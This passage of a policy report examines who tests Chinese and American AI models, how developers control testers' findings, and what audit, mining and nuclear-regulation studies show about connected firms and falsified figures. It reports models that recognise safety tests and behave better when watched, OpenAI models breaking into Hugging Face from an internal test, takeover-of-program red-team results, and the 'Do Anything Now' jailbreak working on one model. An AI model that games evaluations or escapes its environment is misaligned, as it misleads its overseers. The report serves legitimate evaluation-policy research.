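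The people who test, convene and regulate Chinese developers also work closely together. Four people from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote a 2025 CAICT report on AI governance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In March 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and chose the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory to chair it, with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs. These close ties let useful tests become national standards quickly, but they also leave few people in the system whose job is to criticise the tests.

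### What the Chinese benchmarks cover

CAICT's original benchmark tested whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark that restored and extended the original range of tests. It covers deception, loss of control, signs of self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, along with AI agents and uses in sectors such as energy and finance.

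AI Safety in China found that the test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would systematically test for the frontier risks. A developer could therefore hold a CAICT certificate for its coding model or smartphone assistant even if CAICT had never tested whether the model would resist shutdown.

A second institute under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, along with 31 specific risks. The CAC's registration tests also cover 31 risks, so the new benchmark may well use the same list. If it does, it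 will add little on biological weapons or loss of control.

The centre invited companies to help build the benchmark. Engineers from Alibaba or DeepSeek probably know better than officials how their models fail, but they would also learn what the test contains and could train their models to pass it. An institute can limit this risk by letting companies suggest types of question but writing the questions itself.

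Chinese law does not make up for the gaps in these tests. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory picks the models it tests and writes up the results itself. Its first report, which Liu and colleagues later updated, covered seven areas, including whether models could copy themselves or collude with one another. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it has some reason to make competitors look worse. But it describes its methods in the reports, and other researchers can repeat many of the tests.

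Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers, Chinese and foreign. It measures how well each model performs dangerous tasks and how reliably its safeguards work, then combines the two in a risk index for each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the platform's first report in 2025, gives the rise in the highest index that any model had reached over the previous year:

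| Risk area | Rise in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

Because a record high can only rise or stay level, the figures describe the riskiest model available. That is the model that matters if an attacker can choose any of them, but the figures do not show whether the typical model became more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in all four areas. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes in some areas and then improved, so Concordia's results do not support a simple ranking of countries.

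In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase might come from changes to the tests. The difference reported in May is easier to interpret and fits developers' incentives. A model that helps a criminal embarrasses its developer and worries officials, while a tendency to evade control may cause no visible trouble until the model is much more capable.

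DeepSeek commissioned Concordia to assess V4 Pro, which makes Concordia's independence harder to judge. If Concordia hopes for another commission, it has a reason to be lenient. Its public platform offers some protection, because readers would notice if a flattering report for a client contradicted the platform's scores for the same model.

### What American developers allow testers to publish

Testers of American models are usually further from the state, but they often depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared the outside testing of eight developers' models from 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The other five described these terms:

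| Developer | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction | Before release |
| OpenAI | Nine, including METR, Apollo, CAISI and the UK institute | Two to three weeks | Pre-release findings need company approval | Finished after broad internal use |
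| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Google staff rated the severity and wrote the reports | Before release |
| xAI | Unnamed | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction | Finished before broad internal use |
| Z.ai | CAICT | Not stated | No approval needed after release | Finished before broad internal use |

OpenAI's testers can publish freely about tests they run on the released model. They need the company's approval to publish anything they learned before release, and OpenAI has the final say on what its system card includes about their work. Some control is reasonable, since an early report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to get past a safeguard. But a company can use the same control to remove a finding that would only embarrass it, and readers could not tell why it was removed.

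A veto does not make the published findings false. METR published its full report on GPT-5, and if a developer blocked METR's next report, METR might tell people. A veto is more dangerous when the developer never names its testers, as at Google and xAI, because nobody outside would know that a report was missing. Google also pays its testers for their time. One of OpenAI's nine testers was a team from Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder.

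OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended after many of its own staff had started using the model. Testing that finishes just before release can still protect the public, but it is too late to prevent earlier accidents inside the company. One such accident happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an internal test before any public release.

Z.ai's stated terms for outside testers were the best of the five. It gave them a version of its model without filters or safety training, set no limit on their queries and let them publish without its approval. But CAICT, the only outside tester it named, evaluated "general safety issues" and usually leaves companies' names out of what it publishes. A right to publish does little to inform the public if the tester has its own reasons not to use it. METR worked under stricter terms and produced a detailed public report on a named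 model.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than any of these arrangements. It calls for developers to bring in qualified, independent testers and give them enough time, computing power and access, including to model versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is comparably safe to one already found acceptable, or if it cannot find suitable testers after reasonable efforts. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

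Some outside reviewers now examine a developer's reasoning as well as its models. In the first half of 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Reviewing a company's risk assessment can reveal that it ran good tests but drew a convenient conclusion from them. The reviewer needs internal documents to do this, and the company decides whether to share them.

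### Government testers and their interests

CAISI cannot block a model itself, but the US government can. The government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 to allow time for capability assessments, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders do not know what assessment result would have delayed the public release further. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

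CAISI is much more open about Chinese models. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. This last finding is especially credible because it favors a company that CAISI's own department has put on an export blacklist.

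CAISI's choice of what to measure reflects its interests. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking and software engineering, but also political censorship and downloads. CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Download figures help officials track commercial competition but have little to do with whether a model is safe to use.

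The American tester publishes reports that name Chinese models, while CAICT mostly withholds names when it reports on Chinese industry. The UK AI Security Institute has fewer national champions to protect, but it needs the cooperation of American companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts the best performance of any model over time, so readers can see how fast the danger is growing, but it doesn't grade each developer.

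Competitors have the opposite bias, since they gain from finding faults. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A rival's tests can be harsh and expert, and the developer being tested is likely to point out any unfairness. But two companies that test each other every year may learn to go easy on each other.

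### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how these arrangements affect honesty comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits to the state pollution board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board for two years to test what would happen if that changed (*Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

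They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so the plant could not withhold it.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
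- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, many auditors made up acceptable numbers, and their readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when independent measurements showed that 59% did. The board therefore learned of at most one violation in eight.

Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain that the board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

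The researchers introduced the changes together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the experiment. Paying auditors from a pool might have achieved little without the repeat readings, for example, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save effort by never visiting the plant. Measuring dust in a chimney twice is also easier than agreeing on whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen.

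AI testing has adopted little of the Gujarat design. No developer in FLI's comparison accepts a randomly chosen tester. No common pool pays for tests, although public funding for CAISI and the British institute has a similar effect, as do the donations that let METR work without fees. Measurements are repeated when several testers examine the same model, as with GPT-5, but nobody rechecks a random sample of results. Testers' pay does not seem to depend on accuracy anywhere.

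Developers can fairly object to random assignment because only a few organisations can test for severe risks, and giving an unreleased model to an unfamiliar one could expose it to theft. A regulator could partly address this by approving a short list of secure testers and choosing from it at random. China could probably do this sooner than the United States, because its developers already need permission to launch a chatbot. But the pollution board in Gujarat wanted accurate reports and had no stake in the plants, while officials who want a model released may accept results that put its risks just below the limit, even if they are inaccurate.

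### Testing models that anyone can download

Open weights remove several of these problems, because a tester needs no invitation, can switch off the filters, and can publish without asking permission. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a 2026 article, China Economic Review reports that 813 of the 857 Chinese releases SemiAnalysis counted had no safety disclosure. Outsiders can fill part of that gap by testing the models they can download.

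Academics, companies and governments have run outside tests. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping. Gray Swan, an American security company, has published reports on 78 model releases, open and closed. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes every result. Gray Swan's platform is also among OpenAI's outside testers, so the company has ties to at least one developer it grades.

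Open testing can also support a developer's claims, as it did with Z.ai's August warning about GLM-5.3. In September Anthropic's red team gave the model 100 tasks that involve taking over a running program. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a passage reporting that GLM-5.3 gained full control in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. The older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. A two-point gap on 100 tasks might be chance, but the improvement over GLM-5.2 fits Z.ai's warning, and the tester was a competitor with no reason to flatter Z.ai.

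A state-linked developer that publishes its weights is easier for outsiders to test than a private American one that does not. People can test a closed model through its API, but the developer can see their questions, close their accounts or change the model partway through the test. This advantage will shrink if Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, as some have started to do.

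Outsiders can't learn anything from downloaded weights about models that a developer uses only internally, which may be its most capable. Nor can they learn whether DeepSeek's ethics committee met, what it heard, or how well the company guards its unreleased models. Tests run after publication can expose a broken promise and make the next one less believable, but by then people who want to misuse the model can already download it.

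### Models that recognise a test

Even an independent tester with full access can get misleading results if the model behaves better when it detects a test. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, reported on this problem in Chinese models. It adapted an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation, and checked whether the model treated the situation as an evaluation.

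Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of cases, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%, so the problem has no obvious connection with state ties. Clement Neo, the lab's founder, warned that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed", according to the notice for a talk, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*.

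A low score doesn't show that a model is safe either. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's result to weaker reasoning. "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, also worked on V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A model that recognises tests can look safer than a less dangerous one. Suppose one model misbehaves in 20% of real situations and another in 12%, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises 60% of tests, it will misbehave in 8% of them (0.20 × 0.40). If the second recognises 17%, it will misbehave in about 10% (0.12 × 0.83). A regulator choosing between them on these results would approve the more dangerous model. Real models may recognise a test and misbehave anyway, but a tester who does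 not measure how often a model recognises tests cannot know how far to trust a low rate of misbehaviour.

The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI has reported that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed that cites The Decoder. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic in response. When examining an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute changed important details of the test environment to see which affected the model's behaviour.

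Researchers can also look inside a model for the signals that accompany its recognition that it is being tested, suppress them and run the test again. Any laboratory with enough computing power can try this on an open-weight model from Moonshot or DeepSeek. For a closed model, testers need the developer to give them access to the model's internals. The deepest access reported by any of the five companies in FLI's comparison was an API to a version without safety training.

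## Do state-owned and politically connected firms obey safety rules?

AI regulation is too new to show whether state-linked developers break more safety rules than others. Older industries have decades of inspection records, which researchers have used to compare state-owned or politically connected plants and mines with similar ones that are neither.

A firm's closeness to a government can make it less safe in at least three ways. Regulators may punish it more lightly than other firms, local officials may protect it from inspection, and the firm or the officials responsible for it may falsify the figures. The remedy depends on the cause, because a larger fine will not deter a firm that no inspector visits, and extra visits achieve little if the inspectors record false numbers.

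### Public and private plants in the United States

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared government-owned and private facilities that provide the same services under the same federal laws. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They controlled for each facility's state and past record, and for local conditions such as income and unemployment.

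The table shows how government-owned facilities differed from private ones. A gap is statistically significant here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Government-owned facilities | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air-pollution rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air-pollution rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
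| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air-pollution rule in a given year, so a 9% increase adds only about one percentage point. The largest gap in violations was in testing and reporting, where failures also keep outsiders from finding out about other violations. Konisky and Teodoro consider these failures a better sign of how ownership affects management than breaches of health limits, since a dirty river can cause even a well-run utility to break a health limit.

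The paper gives several reasons why regulators might go easier on public bodies. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the residents whom the regulator is supposed to protect. Closing the utility is rarely possible, since it is often the only supplier. Public bodies also have political allies who can help them appeal or win an exemption. For example, Congress let the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, finish a dam that had been blocked under the Endangered Species Act.

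Lenient regulators could explain the extra violations, but so could tight budgets. A public utility needs political approval to raise prices, so repairs may be harder to afford than at a private company. The study cannot determine how much each cause contributes. Its air pollution result also weakens when the comparison includes every type of large facility. Government-owned facilities still broke more rules, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

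Davies and Probst found a similar pattern in water pollution. *Regulating Government* reports that public bodies were more likely than private ones to be in violation. Public bodies also accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, though that share means little by itself because cities run most large American sewage works. Wallsten and Kosec, however, concluded in a 2008 study of drinking water that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 study's own results contain several differences between public and private utilities.

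The American evidence is about full government ownership, which is rare among leading AI developers. If the CAC fined DeepSeek 10 million yuan, the state investors from its second funding round would indirectly bear less than 500,000 yuan of it. Suspending a chatbot is also much easier than closing a waterworks, because the chatbot's users can switch to a competitor the same day. So if regulators spare an AI developer, it will probably be because they want its technology, and ownership is a poor guide to how much they want it.

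### American reactors before and after their sale

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sell power on competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at those reactors with the change over the same period at reactors the utilities kept. This method removes the effect of national trends, such as better equipment, that affected both groups.

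Hausman found that the reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. They also produced considerably more electricity after the sales. The safety estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

They have also proved sensitive to the choice of data and method. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in both and found a much smaller effect on malfunctions, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safer conclusion is that the sales did not noticeably worsen safety. The evidence that they improved it is weaker.

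The study is often relevant to arguments about state ownership, but most of the reactors' sellers were private utilities. Regulators set these utilities' prices to cover their costs, so an idle reactor cost them little. That arrangement resembles Kornai's soft budget constraint. After the sales, an owner lost revenue every day a reactor stood idle, so it had a strong reason to prevent accidents that would cause a long shutdown.

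Hausman warns that this incentive depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. The incentive might also fail at a plant that is about to close anyway, because the owner has little future profit to protect. It could fail in the same way at an AI developer that is running out of money.

AI developers can also lose revenue if officials order a model withdrawn, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Without such an order, an unsafe model costs its owner much less than a broken reactor, which stops earning. The model can keep serving paying customers after it has helped someone plan an attack, and its developer may never learn what happened. Competition therefore gives developers a strong reason to prevent outages but a weaker one to prevent misuse.

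### Former officials and workplace deaths in China

Companies can also be tied to the state through their executives. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studies these personal ties using records of 1,332 worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at listed Chinese companies in mining, oil refining, chemicals, metals and construction. It counts a company as connected if a top executive had previously been at least a vice-mayor of the city where the company was based, or had held a provincial or national post of similar rank.

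Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. They were larger and had more state ownership, so the raw gap could be misleading. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate about three times as high. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the six years, the rate was more than twice as high in the connected years, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to a permanent feature of the company.

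The study controlled for the state's shareholding, which did not consistently predict deaths. An outsider could learn more about safety at these companies from whether a former vice-mayor was in charge than from how much the state owned. If the same is true of AI, the invitations DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, received from China's leaders could be more informative than the size of state investors' stake in the company. However, Fisman and Wang counted only former officials in top jobs, and Liang is not a former official.

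Connected companies also seemed to receive less scrutiny. Among companies whose status changed, newspapers reported a major safety violation in 4.6% of the unconnected years without a worker death and in none of the connected years without one. Reported violations were so rare that this difference could be chance (p = 0.11), and newspapers would have missed many. In years when workers had died, the rate was about 16% for both groups.

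Protection therefore seems to have lasted until someone was killed. Investors apparently valued it, because the shares of connected companies fell by about 8% more than those of unconnected ones in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. The executives themselves suffered little. In 26 cases a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, and in 19 the departing executive took another senior job.

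Regulators that become strict only after a death can still prevent later deaths in an industry where accidents usually kill a few people at a time. They are much less useful against an AI system whose first serious failure might kill thousands, or against open weights, which nobody can recall.

The study's main weakness is that former officials were not assigned to companies at random. A company planning dangerous work might hire one because it expects trouble. Fisman and Wang doubt this, since investors would then have expected the connection to help after an accident, and share prices suggest the opposite. Connected companies could also be better at hiding deaths, but then the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Fisman and Wang call for caution in drawing conclusions about cause.

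A former official could also make a company safer, because politicians may care more than businesspeople about workers and less about profit. Fisman and Wang cite a 2014 study of private Chinese firms by Dong, Luo and Wei as evidence for this view. However, a company could offer generous benefits while neglecting mine ventilation, which is harder to see.

### When inspectors' careers depended on safety

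Fisman and Wang explain their results with a model based on Becker's economics of crime, but in their version the inspectors have interests too. Inspecting a company costs the inspector some trouble, *a*. A fatal accident damages the inspector's career by an amount *D*. A company that neglects safety has a chance *h* of a fatal accident in the first of two periods. If it escapes, it runs the same risk in the second. If it has an accident, it comes under scrutiny and starts to comply. Its total chance of an accident is therefore h + (1 − h)h, which equals h(2 − h). An inspector who thinks that the company neglects safety with probability *r* will find an inspection worthwhile when

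r × h(2 − h) × D > a

Suppose that *h* is 0.1 and *D* is 100. Even if the company is certain to neglect safety, an inspection saves the inspector only 19 (0.19 × 100). The inspector loses 5 by inspecting an ordinary company, so an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of neglect exceeds 26%. The inspector loses 25 by inspecting a connected company, because its executives can complain to the inspector's superiors. Since 25 is more than an inspection can save, the inspector never inspects the connected company, and it can neglect safety freely.

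Now suppose a new law doubles *D* to 200. The inspector will then visit a connected company if the chance of neglect is above 66%, and an ordinary one if it is above 13%. In the model, companies neglect safety just often enough to leave the inspector undecided, so neglect falls from 100% to 66% among connected companies and from 26% to 13% among ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but they show why stronger incentives for officials could have the greatest effect on the companies that officials had been afraid to inspect.

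From 2005, Chinese provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to local officials and safety regulators who missed their safety targets. By mid-2014, 20 of 31 provincial authorities had done so. In provinces that introduced the rules during Fisman and Wang's study period, death rates afterwards were 86% lower at politically connected companies and 30% lower at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across the country anyway, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure. After further adjustments, the gap in deaths between connected and unconnected companies had almost disappeared.

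This is the best evidence here that a government can make the companies closest to it safer if it wants to. The government did this by penalizing officials for the deaths that their ties to the companies had allowed, without having to cut those ties.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and those that depended on coal were more likely to do so. Second, connected companies may have started using their influence to avoid pollution fines instead. Before the rules, they were fined for pollution about as often as other companies. Afterwards they were about 15 percentage points less likely to be fined, although this estimate is less certain when comparing the same companies over time. Officials who would lose a promotion over a worker's death may have had more reason to overlook pollution.

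Something similar could happen with AI if Beijing held officials accountable for only some risks. Chinese regulators already watch closely for forbidden political content. If Beijing also judged them on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons, developers might reduce the risk of cyberattacks while officials paid even less attention to biological weapons.

### Local officials and coal mines

Local officials in China can undermine national safety rules by protecting mine owners. After 81 miners died in Nandan County in July 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner conceal the disaster, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*. Investigators later found that the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

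*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) studied reforms that moved control of the coal industry to local governments and then back to the centre, and found that decentralisation was associated with higher death rates. An earlier draft (Jia and Nie, 2011) describes provincial data from 1995 to 2005 and treats 1998 to 2000 as the years of local control.

Their explanation is that local officials and mine owners can profit together from a cheap but dangerous production method, while the central government bears part of the blame for the deaths but gets little of the money. If this is right, collusion should be worse where officials and owners can make deals more easily, and media exposure should reduce deaths.

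The comparison covers only three years of local control. China was also closing many small mines at that time, and the coal market was weak, so the reform was not the only thing that changed. Comparing death rates before, during and after the reform still gives better evidence than comparing provinces that had always differed.

Local officials also seem to watch one another. *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that a city's coal-mine deaths tended to rise and fall with those of other cities in the same province, but found no such link between neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border. Geology is much the same on both sides of the border, but officials compete for promotion within their own province. This suggests that they may try only as hard as their competitors, though a province-wide safety campaign could produce a similar pattern. There is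 a similar risk that DeepSeek will be only as careful as its rivals, because its release tiers depend on what they have released.

State ties do not always make mines less safe. According to official Chinese figures from the early 2000s, large state-owned mines had far fewer deaths per tonne of coal than small mines run by villages or private owners. The state mines had more machinery, better-trained staff and enough money for ventilation. The difference in death rates may have had little to do with ownership, because mines with more machinery need fewer miners for each tonne. But a government that supplies money and expertise can make a firm safer than a poor private competitor.

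This comparison gives some support to the view that China Mobile or a government-backed AI laboratory might have better security than a struggling start-up. It is weaker evidence about whether such a developer would delay a valuable model, because better ventilation lets a mine keep producing, but a developer that withholds a model gives up the product.

### Numbers that stop just below the limit

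The figures in all these studies depend on someone reporting them honestly. From 2004, Beijing gave each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year. Officials could lose a promotion if their province exceeded it. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang found that provinces reported totals just below the ceiling much more often than totals just above it.

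A bunching test checks whether suspiciously many reported figures fall just below a limit. If a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and nobody tampers with the count, 99 deaths should be about as common as 101. A few extra cases just below the ceiling could be chance. But if 40 provinces reported 98 or 99 deaths and only five reported 101 or 102, somebody was probably adjusting the figures or had an unusually precise way of preventing the last few deaths. Auditors in Gujarat produced the same pattern when they reported pollution just below the legal limit.

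Bunching does not prove fraud, because an official who has reached 99 deaths in November might close every dangerous mine until January, which would save lives and produce the same pattern. The test also misses some kinds of fraud. If every province reported half its deaths, for example, there might be no break at the ceiling.

The finding casts some doubt on the success of the "no safety, no promotion" rules. The rules gave officials a reason to prevent deaths but also to hide them, and connected companies may have found hiding them easier. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces where municipal officials faced these incentives, but both papers rely on reported deaths, so some of the 86% fall could be due to underreporting. Accidents that kill several people are harder to conceal, so a fall in those would be stronger evidence that safety improved. In an interview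 with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing incentives for inspectors to expect them to manipulate the figures as well as improve safety.

Economists could see falsification more clearly after China replaced manual air-pollution reports with automatic ones. Local officials had been able to alter the readings before passing them on, but the new monitors sent data directly to the national government. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022).

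Greenstone and his co-authors compared reported pollution before and after cities installed new monitors. A city's air does not normally become much dirtier on the day technicians switch on a new monitor, so if reported pollution jumps that day and stays high, the earlier reports were probably too low. Cities changed over on different days, so a single dust storm or national holiday could not explain a jump in all of them. Reported levels of coarse particles rose immediately by 35%.

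New instruments can also read higher for technical reasons, so officials may not have falsified the whole difference. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the change, which suggests people had protected themselves too little because they believed the earlier figures.

Automation solved only part of the problem, because even when a monitor measures pollution accurately, someone still has to punish the factory. In the American study, regulators knew about the violations and were still less likely to fine public hospitals and power plants than private ones. Someone could also cheat an automatic monitor by cleaning the air around it.

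### Which of these problems could occur in AI

AI developers that a government relies on could easily face weaker penalties, in the United States as well as in China. The Pentagon would find it awkward to suspend a model its officers use every day, just as a regulator hesitates to close a town's only waterworks. The risk is greatest where a government depends on one developer with no substitute ready. A government that buys from several developers can punish one of them with less disruption to its own work.

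Local officials would probably find it harder to hide problems with a leading AI model than a disaster at a remote mine that few outsiders knew about, because the model has users all over the world and the CAC's head office in Beijing helps approve Chinese chatbots. A city that has invested in a developer might still help conceal an accident inside a data centre, where outsiders would not see it. But the most powerful protector of a company like DeepSeek would be the national government, so moving control to the centre, which seems to have helped in coal mining, cannot solve that problem.

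Falsified data may be the easiest to imagine, because developers do much of the testing themselves. China's registration rules set numerical limits of the kind that produce bunching, such as the 90% pass mark for sampled answers. The CAC has hundreds of these applications and could check whether suspiciously many scores fall just above the limits. Some bunching would be innocent, since a company may retrain its model until it passes and then stop. The CAC could tell the difference by repeating the tests on a random sample of models.

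Outsiders cannot do this check because the scores are not public. If a model's weights are open, they can at least repeat the developer's tests, much as the new monitors allowed a comparison with the old reports.

Many of these studies relied on death counts that don't exist for AI. When a miner dies, the victim and the employer can be identified. If someone uses a model to help plan an attack, investigators may not discover which model it was or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. The worst AI accidents are also too rare to compare across developers.

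Suppose that ten connected developers each have a 3% chance of a disaster every year, and ten unconnected ones each have a 1% chance. After five years, there is still a 22% chance (0.97^50) that none of the connected developers has had a disaster. Fisman and Wang could detect a threefold difference in risk because they had data on more than a thousand deaths. Gathering that much evidence about AI developers would require an unacceptable number of disasters.

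For the same reason, governments would find it hard to copy the "no safety, no promotion" rules. In the inspector's calculation, *D* is close to zero if the harm happens abroad or nobody can trace it to a model. Governments could instead judge officials on the number of incidents that developers report, but officials would then benefit from hearing about fewer incidents. Judging them on test results that another body can repeat would give them fewer chances to cheat, although they would still have an incentive to prefer an easy test.

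## Safety and secrecy in state-run nuclear power and aviation

A country can lose hundreds of miners a year and keep its mines open, but few reactors or airlines would survive a comparable record, because one disaster can frighten customers everywhere. Governments that own reactors or airlines therefore have a strong reason to make them safe. Some have succeeded, but they have often been reluctant to explain failures to outsiders.

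### Agencies that promoted what they regulated

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and deciding whether those stations were safe. Every delay over safety set back the agency's efforts to get stations built. At public hearings in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as well as the AEC assumed.

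Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The split removed a reason for leniency, but many of the same people were still regulating the industry in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC retained some of the AEC's promotional outlook.

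The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own reactors. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that lowering the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers warned other plants and said they would correct the fault, but had not done so when the Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986. At the end of a badly run test, operators pressed the shutdown button, which lowered the rods and probably helped to set off the explosion. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on Soviet accounts that year and mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 they revised their report and attributed the accident much more to the reactor's design.

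Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident on the evening of 28 April 1986, after workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away had detected the fallout. Soviet officials hid an earlier disaster for far longer. A tank of nuclear waste exploded at a plutonium works in the Urals in 1957, and the Western public heard little about it until an exiled Soviet biologist, Zhores Medvedev, described it in 1976. The CIA had known for years but had not made it public, so outsiders cannot count on a rival government to expose an accident.

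Japan had private power companies, but its nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at the plant. In the 1990s officials had asked power companies to draft reasons for not preparing for a long blackout.

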